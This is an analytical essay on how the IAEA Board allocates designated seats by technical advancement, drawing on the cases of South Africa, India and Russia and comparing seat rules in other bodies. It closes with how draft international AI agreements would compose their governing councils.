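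Disarmament may still have been necessary for South Africa to regain its seat. The members never had to decide whether to seat a democratic South Africa that kept its bombs, and some of those that welcomed it in 1994 would surely have objected. But they could have rewarded disarmament by itself between 1991 and 1994, and they did not. Other governments could learn from this that giving up nuclear weapons would not bring back a seat lost for another reason.

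*International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a page by South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO), uses the old technical terms, saying that the country holds Africa's only designated seat because of its "advanced nuclear infrastructure". On a literal reading, that had been true all along, and all that had changed was that the Board's finding about Egypt was no longer useful.

Disarmament seems to have brought South Africa more prestige through a different post, the chairmanship of the Board. In 2016 the Board elected South Africa's ambassador as chairman, a position the country had last held in 1959. *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors* (SAnews, 2016) reports that the country's foreign minister called the election an affirmation of South African leadership on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy. The claim flatters South Africa, but it is plausible because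 members choose a chairman each year and can consider a country's record without presenting their choice as a measure of its technology.

### India keeps its seat after a nuclear test

India's first nuclear test was much more closely related to the Agency's work than apartheid was. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful experiment with possible uses in mining and earth-moving.

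Pakistan raised India's test at the Board in June and suggested that it might affect the Agency's technical assistance programme. Every governor who spoke, apart from India's, expressed concern. Nobody proposed condemning the test, let alone reconsidering India's seat. India's governor said that India had broken no treaty or agreement. Canada disagreed because it considered the test a breach of the terms on which it had supplied the reactor.

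India had never signed the NPT, and the Canadian reactor was not under IAEA safeguards. The Board did not use its formal powers against India because it had no safeguards violation to judge. South Africa had not broken a safeguards agreement in 1977 either, so the lack of a violation does not explain why members later treated it so differently.

Politics better explains why South Africa lost its seat and India did not. India was a leading member of the non-aligned movement and had been the first country to raise South Africa's racial policies in the UN General Assembly. The developing countries that removed South Africa had no wish to remove India. In 1976, two years after India's nuclear test, they asked the Board to review only South Africa's designation, though South Africa had not tested a device. India was again a designated member in September 1977. It appears on the IAEA's list of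 continuing members for that month and was not among those elected in 1976.

By then, delegates were already thanking India for offering to host the 1979 Conference, and Mexico's delegate praised India's achievements in nuclear technology. Homi Sethna, who had headed India's Atomic Energy Commission at the time of the test, presided over the 1979 Conference and put the motion against South Africa to the vote.

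The test had other consequences for India. Fischer links it to tighter American export law in 1978 and to growing doubts about the trade in nuclear technology. Countries that sold nuclear equipment could restrict sales without persuading a majority of the Board. India tested weapons again in 1998 and has still kept its seat.

Replacing India would also have been difficult in practice. The Board probably counted it among the nine most advanced states in the world, since the other likely candidates fill only eight of the nine places. If so, members who wanted to remove it would first have had to drop it from the nine and then declare another country the most advanced in the Middle East and South Asia. Pakistan, the obvious rival, had a much smaller programme at the time.

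### Russia keeps its seat after invading Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, on 4 March. The plant was a civilian facility under IAEA safeguards and belonged to another member, so its seizure is the most direct clash so far between a designated member's behaviour and the Agency's purposes.

The Board criticised Russia repeatedly. In September 2022 it voted 26 to 2, with 7 abstentions, to call on Russia to end its actions at the plant. Russia and China voted against, and India and South Africa were among those abstaining. The 26 votes were seven more than Egypt had needed to replace South Africa, on a Board only one member larger.

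Yet the Board has designated Russia every year, most recently in June 2026, when the EU protested but conceded that the decision rested on Article VI.A.1. South Africa's delegate read the article the same way when he defended his country's seat in 1976, and in 1979 the European Community argued that politics should play no part in checking credentials. European governments could not now cite the 1977 decision as a precedent for judging conduct without admitting that the finding about Egypt was a fiction.

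The Board would have to make a much more obviously false claim to remove Russia. Russia has the world's largest uranium enrichment capacity and builds more reactors abroad than any other country, so nobody could seriously place it outside the top ten. Even if the Board did, Russia would return as Eastern Europe's most advanced state unless the Board also found that another state in the region, such as Ukraine, was more advanced.

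Russia has fared worse where members vote directly on who gets a seat. In October 2022 it failed to win enough votes to stay on the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization. It was standing in a category for states "of chief importance in air transport", which resembles the IAEA's rule for the most advanced states. But the aviation body's members elect the states in that category by secret ballot, so they could deny Russia a seat without claiming that its aviation had become unimportant.

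### What it takes to remove a designated member

| | South Africa, 1977 | India, 1974 | Russia, 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable basis for the seat | Leading state in Africa | Among the nine most advanced | Among the ten most advanced |
| Possible rival in its area | Egypt | Pakistan | Ukraine |
| Board majority | For replacing it | Concern, but no proposal to act | For criticising it |
| Political support | Western states defended the procedure | Non-aligned countries | China, with many others abstaining |
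| Outcome | Lost the seat until 1995 | Kept the seat | Kept the seat |

Removing an area's leading state requires another to replace it, but the replacement's technology matters less than the text suggests. Ukraine has 15 power reactors and its own uranium mines, a far stronger claim than Egypt had. But Egypt had the support of other African states, and South Africa held its seat only as Africa's leading state.

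South Africa was also unusually isolated. Even the governments that voted for it in 1979 took care to condemn apartheid, and they defended its legal rights more than its place in the Agency. India, by contrast, had support across the developing world. Russia has an ally in China, and many countries would rather abstain than choose a side. The Agency also needs Russia's cooperation to keep its staff at Zaporizhzhia, which makes expelling Russia from the Board more dangerous than expelling South Africa was.

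Designated members have another reason to be careful about removing one of their own: if a majority can decide that one of them is no longer advanced, it can do the same to the others. In the 1977 vote, it is likely that eight of the other eleven designated members voted to keep South Africa and that most of the votes for Egypt came from elected members. Today, if the full Board voted and all 13 designated members voted to keep one of their own, its opponents would need 18 of the 22 elected members to remove it.

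## Whether technical advancement or restraint can be measured

In 1977 the Board could find Egypt more advanced than South Africa because no published standard for measuring advancement contradicted the finding, and there is still no such standard. Each year the Board designates members in a single alphabetical list, and since 1957 it has not disclosed which of them it considers among the most advanced in the world and which are only the most advanced in their areas.

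Some members doubted that it was legal to designate Board members alphabetically. In June 1994 the Board asked a working group whether the practice conformed to Article VI.A.1, according to the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1994). The group that took up the question in 1995 found it very complex. The IAEA reports that the group's members agreed the practice was "satisfactory and should be continued", at least for the time being, but they did not answer whether it conformed to the Statute.

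### What a vague standard avoids and what it costs

An alphabetical list does not rank states, so no government is told each June that its nuclear programme has fallen in rank, and a government that narrowly misses a seat does not learn which rival it needs to displace. States can also take turns in a seat, as Belgium and the Netherlands do, without anyone having to explain how their relative positions changed in a year. According to an IAEA summary, opponents of reform in 1994 saw no reason to change a procedure that had long given good results.

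Because the criteria are vague, a government that wants a designated seat cannot find out how to get one. Chile complained that the criteria were "vague and lack transparency". South Africa, 17 years after losing its seat to Egypt, asked for more openness about what qualified a country. Vagueness is especially damaging if an agency wants to use seats as an incentive, because a government can't tell how much restraint would improve its chance of a seat unless it knows what the Board will count.

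Agreeing on a clearer standard was hard because governments tended to suggest criteria on which they would do well. In the written comments that the IAEA collected in 1994, South Korea, which had a growing reactor industry, wanted to reward the design, construction and operation of nuclear power plants. Ukraine pointed to its 14 reactors. India listed nuclear facilities, scientific manpower, population and gross domestic product, but not membership of the NPT, which it had not joined. Egypt, which had a modest nuclear programme but belonged to the NPT and was influential in Africa, wanted the Board to consider NPT membership and a state's political role in its region.

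Mexico proposed counting support for non-proliferation and prompt payment of dues. France and the United Kingdom wanted Board members to support the Agency's objectives, a condition so loose that almost every member would claim to meet it. Several of these suggestions were sensible, but every delegation could estimate how each one would affect its own country's chances of a seat.

### Belgium and Spain propose formulas

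In 1969, Belgium tried to replace judgement with figures in allocating Board seats. Mayhew describes a plan with three categories of seats. Two depended on installed nuclear power capacity and on fuel-cycle activity (the industrial steps from processing uranium to handling spent fuel). The third was for states with "manifold interests in or contribution to nuclear technology", which would still have required judgement.

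Spain proposed a much stricter rule in June 1982. It would have set the number of seats by dividing the Agency's membership by a figure chosen by the Board, the same for every area. The designated seats would have gone to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, according to information the Agency had verified. Spain expected 20 states to qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987, on a Board of about 43. In a text the IAEA reproduced, Spain said that the existing number of designated seats offered no good solution to the "equal state of advancement of some Members" from Western Europe.

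Spain's formula had the advantage that anyone could check the result. Generating capacity is a single number, reactors are hard to hide, and the Agency's staff would have measured capacity instead of the governments that wanted the seats. Under this rule, the Board could not have claimed that Egypt was Africa's leading nuclear state. From 1984 South Africa had the only working power reactor on the continent, so the formula would probably have put the apartheid government back on the Board.

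A single number also leaves out a great deal. Australia, with no power reactors, would have scored zero despite its uranium mines and respected research programme. So would Italy after closing its last reactors in 1990, and Germany after 2023. The rule would have encouraged governments to build reactors and keep them running, whether or not they needed the electricity. It would have given a state no credit for having nuclear weapons or for renouncing them.

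The IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1991) reports that one participant warned the Conference might eventually have to review the entire Statute. The participant said nuclear power was no longer a viable option for a number of countries, so advancement in it might stop being relevant to Board membership.

### Six models in 1988

In 1988, a working group chaired by Brazil examined six ways of dividing Board seats among the areas. Each used one factor: the number of member states, population, nuclear power development, nuclear research capability, production of source material, or assessed contributions to the budget. According to the group, the analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor" as the standard for an ideal Board.

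The simplest model gives each area seats in proportion to its number of member states. In 1995 the Sherry Group, a group of members that wanted a larger Board organised into the five regions used elsewhere in the UN, published figures that show the effect of this model. The first two columns of numbers below come from its table, which the IAEA reproduced. The third divides the same 35 seats in proportion to membership.

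| Region in 1995 | Members | Seats held | Seats in proportion to members | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 27 | 11 | 7.6 | −3.4 |
| Latin America | 20 | 6 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Eastern Europe | 17 | 4 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| Africa | 28 | 5.3 | 7.8 | +2.5 |
| Asia | 33 | 8.7 | 9.2 | +0.6 |
| Total | 125 | 35 | 35 | 0 |

Africa would gain two or three seats, mostly from the Western group, which includes North America and Australia. In 1977, by contrast, dividing seats purely by financial contributions would have given North American and European members, who paid more than 80% of assessed contributions, at least 27 of the 34 seats instead of 14.

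Both calculations are easy, and nobody disputes how many members Africa has. Choosing the factor is harder, because the choice largely decides who benefits. The General Conference did not choose one. The IAEA's *Revision of Article VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1988), the resolution that followed the report, only asked the Board to re-establish a working group and continue examining proposals.

### A points system with weights

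If no single factor is good enough, the obvious next step is to combine several. In 1995 Belgium circulated a scheme that Aamodt, Binner and Böhm had drawn up in 1989, building on an assessment from 1977. It gives a country a mark of up to seven on each of seven items, multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results:

total = 7 × power + 7 × fuel cycle + 5 × safety + 5 × research + 3 × collaboration + 3 × other applications + 1 × uranium

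The weights add up to 31, so the highest possible total is 217. Nuclear power and the fuel cycle account for 45% of it. Uranium production, the only activity that Article VI.A.1 names, accounts for 3%.

Which of two countries ranks as more advanced can depend on the weights. For example, one country might have many power reactors but no uranium mines, while another has uranium, good research and wide medical use of nuclear technology, but hardly any nuclear power.

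| Item | Weight | Mark of the power producer | Mark of the uranium producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power and industry | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Fuel cycle | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Research | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| International collaboration | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Other applications | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Uranium production | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Total with these weights | | 146 | 111 |
| Total if every item counts equally | | 28 | 31 |

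The power producer wins easily under the 1989 weights and loses if every item counts equally. Which result is right depends on what governments think the Board is for, so no laboratory measurement could settle it. Governments had been arguing about the Board's purpose since 1956.

The scheme also relied on opinion for much of its measurement. Assessors would have had to score a country's entire research programme from one to seven. The scheme incorporated suggestions from "countries competing for designation", so some of the candidates had helped to set the test. Because the scores were imprecise, users were advised to treat countries with only slightly different totals as equal, which would not have helped a Board choose between two close rivals for the last seat.

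Restraint hardly counted towards the total. A state's technical contribution to safeguards and to the aims of non-proliferation was one of four parts of the item on international collaboration, and that whole item made up less than a tenth of the total.

The Philippines offered a more radical definition the same year. Its ambassador wanted to limit the Board to states that had joined the NPT or a comparable arrangement. The director of its nuclear research institute listed criteria for "most advanced" that excluded the ability to make nuclear weapons, and added that a country should not count as advanced if it failed to comply with agreements such as the NPT. This would have made "most advanced" depend partly on conduct without amending the Statute. It also stretched the ordinary meaning of the words, since a country can have excellent technology and still break a treaty.

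### The expert group's indicators, 1995–97

In June 1995 the Board set up an expert group on designation, open to all members and led by successive Japanese ambassadors. Two years later, in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), the Board's chairman reported a "fair measure of support" for its criteria and indicators, which fell under seven headings:

| Criterion | Indicators that assessors could count | Indicators they could answer yes or no, or grade |
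|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Power reactors; generating capacity, in total and per person; nuclear share of power generation; operating experience; research reactors and test facilities; technology transfers | Ability to design, build, upgrade and decommission reactors; ability to make major components |
| Source material and fuel cycle | Output of uranium, enriched uranium, fuel and heavy water; capacity for conversion; reprocessing plants and their output | Exploration; use of low-grade ore; recycling of plutonium; treatment, storage and disposal of waste |
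| Radiation protection and safety | None | Independent regulator; use of IAEA standards and conventions; monitoring; staff training |
| Research and development | Papers; patents; budget; researchers with doctorates | University research; internationally recognised programmes |
| Nuclear applications | Production and use of radioisotopes; authorised facilities | Use in medicine, food, farming, water research, geology, environmental monitoring and industry |
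| International collaboration | Training courses; trainees and visitors received; experts lent to the Agency; payments to the Agency | None |
| Safeguards and non-proliferation | None | NPT membership; comprehensive safeguards agreement; membership of a nuclear-weapon-free zone; adherence to export guidelines |

The experts also put two items under non-proliferation that they thought would be hard to measure: commitment to the peaceful use of nuclear energy and commitment to universal nuclear disarmament.

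The group could not agree on weights, which matter a lot even within one row of the table. The United States leads on total generating capacity, but nuclear power supplied only about a fifth of its electricity in the 1990s, compared with over half of Belgium's. The chairman thought agreement was not absolutely necessary "or perhaps even possible", and proposed that the Board use the unweighted list as guidelines.

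Guidelines would have given governors the relevant facts, making it harder to describe Egypt as more advanced than South Africa. But each governor could still have chosen which facts to stress. The proposed guidelines were part of the larger package that failed in 1997, and Mayhew reports that nobody has tried anything comparable since.

The experts disagreed about whether two parts of the list, financial contributions and the entire non-proliferation section, belonged there at all. This can't be because these parts were hard to measure. The Agency knows exactly who has paid, and anyone can look up which states belong to the NPT. Four of the six non-proliferation indicators were easier to check than a country's ability to manufacture reactor parts, an indicator nobody disputed.

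The more likely explanation is that these indicators would have changed who looked qualified. A comprehensive safeguards agreement opens all of a country's nuclear material to inspection. Neither India nor the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have one. If such an agreement had been a condition for designation in 2025–26, six of the 13 designated members would not have met it. If it had been one indicator among dozens, those six would have lost only a few points, but the Board would have put on record that it considered renunciation a qualification.

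### How other organisations choose

Several other international bodies reserve seats for important states. Of the five founding treaties below, all but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 are in force.

| Body | Rule for selected seats | Who judges | How a state can lose its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization (ILO), Governing Body | 10 of 28 government seats for states of "chief industrial importance" | The Governing Body, after advice from an impartial committee | The Governing Body revises the list |
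| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), Council | Adequate representation for states important in air transport and for large providers of navigation facilities | All members, by ballot every three years | It loses an election |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO), Council | 10 of 40 seats for the largest interests in shipping services and 10 for those in seaborne trade | All members, by ballot every two years | It loses an election |
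| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), Executive Council | 16 of 41 seats, as a rule, for states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions | Regional groups, using published data, followed by election | It loses an election, or the members suspend its rights |
| Test-ban treaty organisation, planned Executive Council | At least a third of each region's seats for nuclear capability and contributions to monitoring | Regional groups, using international data | Others outrank it, or the members suspend its rights |

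The ILO's rule is the closest to the IAEA's. It rewards the size of a country's industry and ignores how that country treats its workers, even though the ILO sets labour standards. Unlike the IAEA, the ILO gives states a way to appeal. Under the ILO's 1919 constitution, the Council of the League of Nations settled disputes over which eight states qualified. India protested at being left out and won a place in 1922. Today a state can appeal to the ILO's annual conference. Removing the privilege is much harder. A 1986 amendment would abolish the ten reserved seats, but it needs the consent of at least five of the states that hold them, and by 2025 it was still not in force.

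Shipping best shows what happens when a rule has a measurable meaning. The IMO's founding convention required at least eight of the 14 members of its safety committee to be the "largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the members passed over Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage. Foreigners owned many of the ships under the two countries' flags and had registered them there for lower costs and lighter regulation. In 1960 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the phrase referred to registered tonnage and that the committee was therefore not properly constituted.

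An objective measure therefore protected two small states from the larger ones. A similar court opinion could have helped South Africa in 1977. But the measure was a poor guide to which countries ran the world's shipping, and it rewarded governments for attracting registrations. Precise rules generally have this weakness, because governments can improve the number without improving what it is meant to represent.

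The OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, considers both capability and conduct in allocating seats on its Executive Council. Sixteen seats favour states with large chemical industries, which also have the most plants for inspectors to visit. But a state can serve only if it has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and so promised to give up chemical weapons. It does not need to have fulfilled that promise. The United States served on the Council for years while it was still destroying its stockpile, which it finished doing in 2023.

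The members can also act against a state that breaks the promise. In April 2021, after investigators had found that Syria's air force used chemical weapons, they voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and to stand for the Council. They explicitly used a rule about compliance, so they did not have to claim that Syria's chemical industry had shrunk.

The test-ban treaty comes closest to rewarding work on verification. Each region would fill at least a third of its seats according to "nuclear capabilities relevant to the Treaty", together with any or all of three other criteria: the number of monitoring facilities a state hosts, its expertise in monitoring technology, and its contribution to the budget. With each region's third rounded up, that makes at least 20 of the 51 seats. Each of the six regions would decide the order of priority among the three criteria,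 so the drafters did not settle the weights either.

Another seat in each region would go to whichever state had waited longest, with alphabetical order breaking ties. An annex assigns every state to a region, so none would be left without one, and it places Israel in the Middle East and South Asia. These rules have not been properly tested because the treaty needs ratification by 44 named states to take effect, and nine have not ratified it, including China, India, Russia and the United States.

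### Russia's defeats in other councils

Russia lost several elections at international agencies after it invaded Ukraine. The first was in October 2022, when it received 80 of the 86 votes it needed to keep its ICAO seat. It ran again in September 2025 and received 87 votes, but the threshold had risen to 93. In November 2023 it lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, while Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine won seats for Eastern Europe. In December 2023 it lost its place among the IMO's ten leading providers of shipping services, when Liberia joined that group, and it failed to win it back in November 2025.

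These defeats are strong evidence that a capability criterion protects a state much less when all the members vote. Russia lost on three different councils, and twice on two of them, which the members' judgement about the war explains far better than a decline in technical capability. A purely technical explanation is still possible, because Russia's aviation and shipping did shrink under sanctions.

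Elections have drawbacks as a way to reward restraint. Delegates vote in secret and give no reasons, so a losing government can't be sure what would change the result. Members may also vote for a regional partner, or in exchange for support in another election. Russia received 87 votes in 2025, from almost half of those voting, more than three years into the war. Members can use their votes to punish bad conduct but don't have to, and a state considering restraint can't be sure they will remember it.

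### Is contribution to verification easier to measure than restraint?

Contributions to verification are much easier to count. An organisation knows how many monitoring stations a country hosts, whether they send data, how many experts the country has lent and whether it has paid its dues. It can update these figures every year without inspecting anyone. The incentive is also mostly good, since an extra monitoring station is useful to other states even if the host built it only to win a seat. ICAO has recognised a similar service since the 1940s by favouring states that provide large air navigation facilities, although the members still decide by ballot.

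The figures reflect wealth and geography as well as effort. Large countries have more suitable places for seismic stations, and rich ones can lend more scientists. The test-ban treaty fixes the location of its monitoring facilities, so a small state could not earn many points by offering to host more. Dividing contributions of money and staff by national income would make them fairer to compare, but it would give members another weight to dispute.

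A state shows restraint only if it holds back from something it could have done. Treaty membership is easy to check but is weak evidence that a state is holding back. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement while it secretly worked on a bomb, as inspectors discovered in 1991. Iraq would have passed two of the expert group's four yes-or-no tests.

Inspections are better evidence. If a country has also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, the IAEA can conclude that all of its nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It does so for more than 70 states a year, including Japan and Germany, which could plausibly have built weapons, but also countries with hardly any nuclear industry. Inspectors check for hidden activity and have no reason to ask what a government gave up.

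An agency that wanted to reward restraint would therefore have to measure capability as well. A threshold might be enough, such as whether a country has an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce material for a bomb. The agency would not need a full ranking, which the expert group could not produce. Japan would meet the threshold. But such a threshold would give states a reason to build a plant so that they could be rewarded for not misusing it, which is a worse incentive than any in the present Statute.

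Measuring contributions avoids that problem, but contributions are a poor proxy for restraint. The United States and Russia host more of the test-ban treaty's monitoring facilities than any other countries, and each has thousands of nuclear warheads. In November 2023, Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty but promised to keep its stations running. Under a rule that counted stations, Russia's score would not have changed.

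## Who would govern an international AI agency under current proposals

Drafters of AI treaties have to choose whether to allocate board seats by capability, equality or conduct, as the IAEA's founders did, and the most detailed drafts mostly favour powerful states. Under one of these drafts, countries that don't build dangerous AI receive profits and market access, but the board seats go to other countries.

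In mid-2023, academics, companies, governments, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General all raised the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, regrets that nobody had a substantive plan at the time. Robert Trager and colleagues came closest, proposing an International AI Organisation that would certify whole countries' regulation of AI, whereas the IAEA monitors particular facilities. Maas and Villalobos also reviewed proposals for new AI institutions in 2023.

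Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would set standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), check that countries met them and help spread the benefits. It would grow out of cooperation between national testing institutes and might eventually inspect data centres. A companion treaty would stop members from exporting large quantities of advanced AI chips to any state not found compliant with the agency's standards. Belfield does not say who would judge compliance or whether the agency would have a board. This is a large gap, because whoever judged compliance would control other countries' supply of chips.

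*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines how existing security agreements distribute power. It finds that governing bodies often favour states with advanced capabilities while trying to represent every region, and concludes that AI institutions would have to find a similar balance. It leaves the design of such a body to future work.

### Three proposals that specify a board

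The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, has published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, hosted on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of its wording with the MIRI agreement but creates a very different council.

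Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project in which several governments would build advanced AI together. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposal is modeled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964.

| Proposal | Who sits on the board | How votes count | Who can block a decision alone | What seats follow |
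|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China; others by negotiation | Consensus | Any member | Capability and bargaining power |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | One vote each; a majority or two-thirds | Nobody | Existing rank for five seats, geography for ten |
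| Forethought | Every country with more than 1% of the investment | In proportion to equity; a majority or two-thirds | The United States | Investment |

Three of these four proposals specify a board, which is probably unusual. Forethought remarks that most proposals on this scale "stay very high-level".

In all three drafts, the provisions that set up the board include no procedure for removing a member. Elected members under the book's treaty leave after two years, and a country in Forethought's project would presumably lose its seat if its investment fell to 1% or less. The United States and China could not lose their seats on MIRI's council in either of these ways. All three drafts therefore share the IAEA's difficulty in dealing with a powerful member that behaves badly.

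### A council of two or a council of fifteen

MIRI's agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times that amount. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

An Executive Council would set policy and the budget, appoint the Director-General and approve challenge inspections, which investigate suspected violations. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions of the technical body that ran the agreement day to day.

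MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the draft is bilateral because the two countries lead the world in AI by a substantial margin. This is a stricter capability criterion than the IAEA's. Scher and colleagues also argue that an agreement is easier to adapt if fewer parties have to approve changes. Other states could negotiate their way onto the council, and the members could invite some to join discussions without a vote, as the IAEA Board once did with Ghana and Tunisia.

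The council that Scher and colleagues propose has two members and decides by consensus. They say it emulates the IAEA's Board, but it looks more like the commissions that the United States and the Soviet Union created to carry out arms treaties. Wasil and colleagues describe the successor to those commissions under New START, the 2011 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. It also worked by consensus, and it stopped being useful when Russia stayed away. By January 2023, Russia had not attended a session since October 2021 and had halted inspections.

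The same weakness could affect inspections under the AI agreement. As worded, Article III, which sets up the council, would allow the United States or China to refuse to approve a challenge inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by letting each country verify the other's compliance independently, including with satellites and other intelligence. This may be enough for two governments with large intelligence services, but other members would have to rely on what those two chose to share.

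Consensus could also make it hard to tighten the rules. The Director-General could lower the limits on training immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days either council member could let the change lapse. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate controls on arms and dual-use exports, also decides by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to its control lists.

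The treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids these vetoes. Its council would have 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would each hold a seat, and all parties would elect the other ten members, spread fairly across regions. If everyone voted, eight votes could order a challenge inspection, even if the United States and China both objected. Choosing the Director-General would take a two-thirds vote, so the ten elected members could do it over the objections of all five permanent members.

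That would make the agency much harder to obstruct, but also much harder to create. Scher and colleagues expect militarily and economically powerful countries to join only if it suits their interests, and neither AI superpower has an obvious reason to accept a council that could outvote both of them.

The five reserved seats also fit AI poorly. Russia would have one, while Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies are essential to making advanced chips, would have to stand for election. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have no obvious route to a seat. Because its status is disputed, Scher and colleagues suggest that it follow their agreement from outside, as it does the NPT.

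Both drafts require every party to accept the ban on superintelligence, so every council member would have accepted it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a similar entry condition. Beyond accepting the ban, a state would not improve its chance of a seat by giving up more than others.

Under MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would receive seats because the agreement cannot work without them. Their seats could look like a reward for restraint, since these two countries would also give up the most. Scher and colleagues expect that later members may include states with "specific leverage over AI development". A government that wanted a seat would therefore have a reason to acquire such leverage before negotiating, which is close to the opposite of rewarding restraint.

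### Forethought's votes for investors and profits for abstainers

Forethought's project would have nine founding members: the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The equity would be divided as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
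| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States, with 52%, could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need a two-thirds majority. The United States could block any of these, and could pass them with the support of all the other founders, whose combined 15% would bring the total to 67%.

Forethought's summary of the plan includes a further safeguard, requiring six of the nine founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty text at the end does not. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only the remaining equity counted, the American share of the vote would rise to 52 out of 77, or just over two-thirds. Without the founders' safeguard, the United States could then make even major decisions alone.

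Forethought concedes that so small a group of founders would be unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to limit American control at all. The main historical warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might well see Forethought's project the same way, because it would be invited to join only as a later investor.

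The plan comes closest to rewarding restraint in its treatment of countries outside the project. Such a country would be "in good standing" if it had verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and had not attacked members, for instance by hacking. It would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would bar outside countries that were not in good standing from AI-related trade.

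These benefits are substantial, and probably worth more to most governments than a vote on a board. But the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. It is unclear whether the equity set aside for countries in good standing would carry votes, but this would hardly matter for most of them. Half of the 10% would be shared equally, so if 100 countries qualified, each would get 0.05% from that half.

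Most of those countries also could not attempt a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is about fifty times the size of GPT-4's, so much of the money would go to countries that had given up nothing to qualify. This is consistent with the plan's other aims, which are to share benefits fairly and to discourage theft and sabotage.

Deciding whether a country was in good standing would count as a major decision, so the United States could veto it. A country that showed restraint would therefore be relying on the judgement of the United States, its main competitor.

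### How existing AI bodies choose their members

Governments have so far created AI bodies that advise, test or cooperate, so membership in them is less contentious than a seat on a board that judges violations. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, as the United Nations reported in *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no governing seats.

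The UN's AI panel is made up of 40 experts rather than states. The Secretary-General recommended them and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States had asked for a recorded vote. Every UN member could vote on the appointments, however little AI it had, so the principle of equality applied to choosing the panel rather than to sitting on it. The panel reviews existing research and issues a report every year.

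National AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments, formed a network in 2024. Belfield lists its founders as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The list follows alliances at least as much as technical ability, since it leaves out China, the second-ranking AI power. The network exists to share information and test models jointly, so members need expertise and a willingness to cooperate, but they do not have to limit their own AI development.

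China has taken the opposite approach with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, making their countries founding members, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The 29 included Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

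More countries soon followed. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam sent representatives to a signing on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement, according to a ministry spokesperson cited in Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

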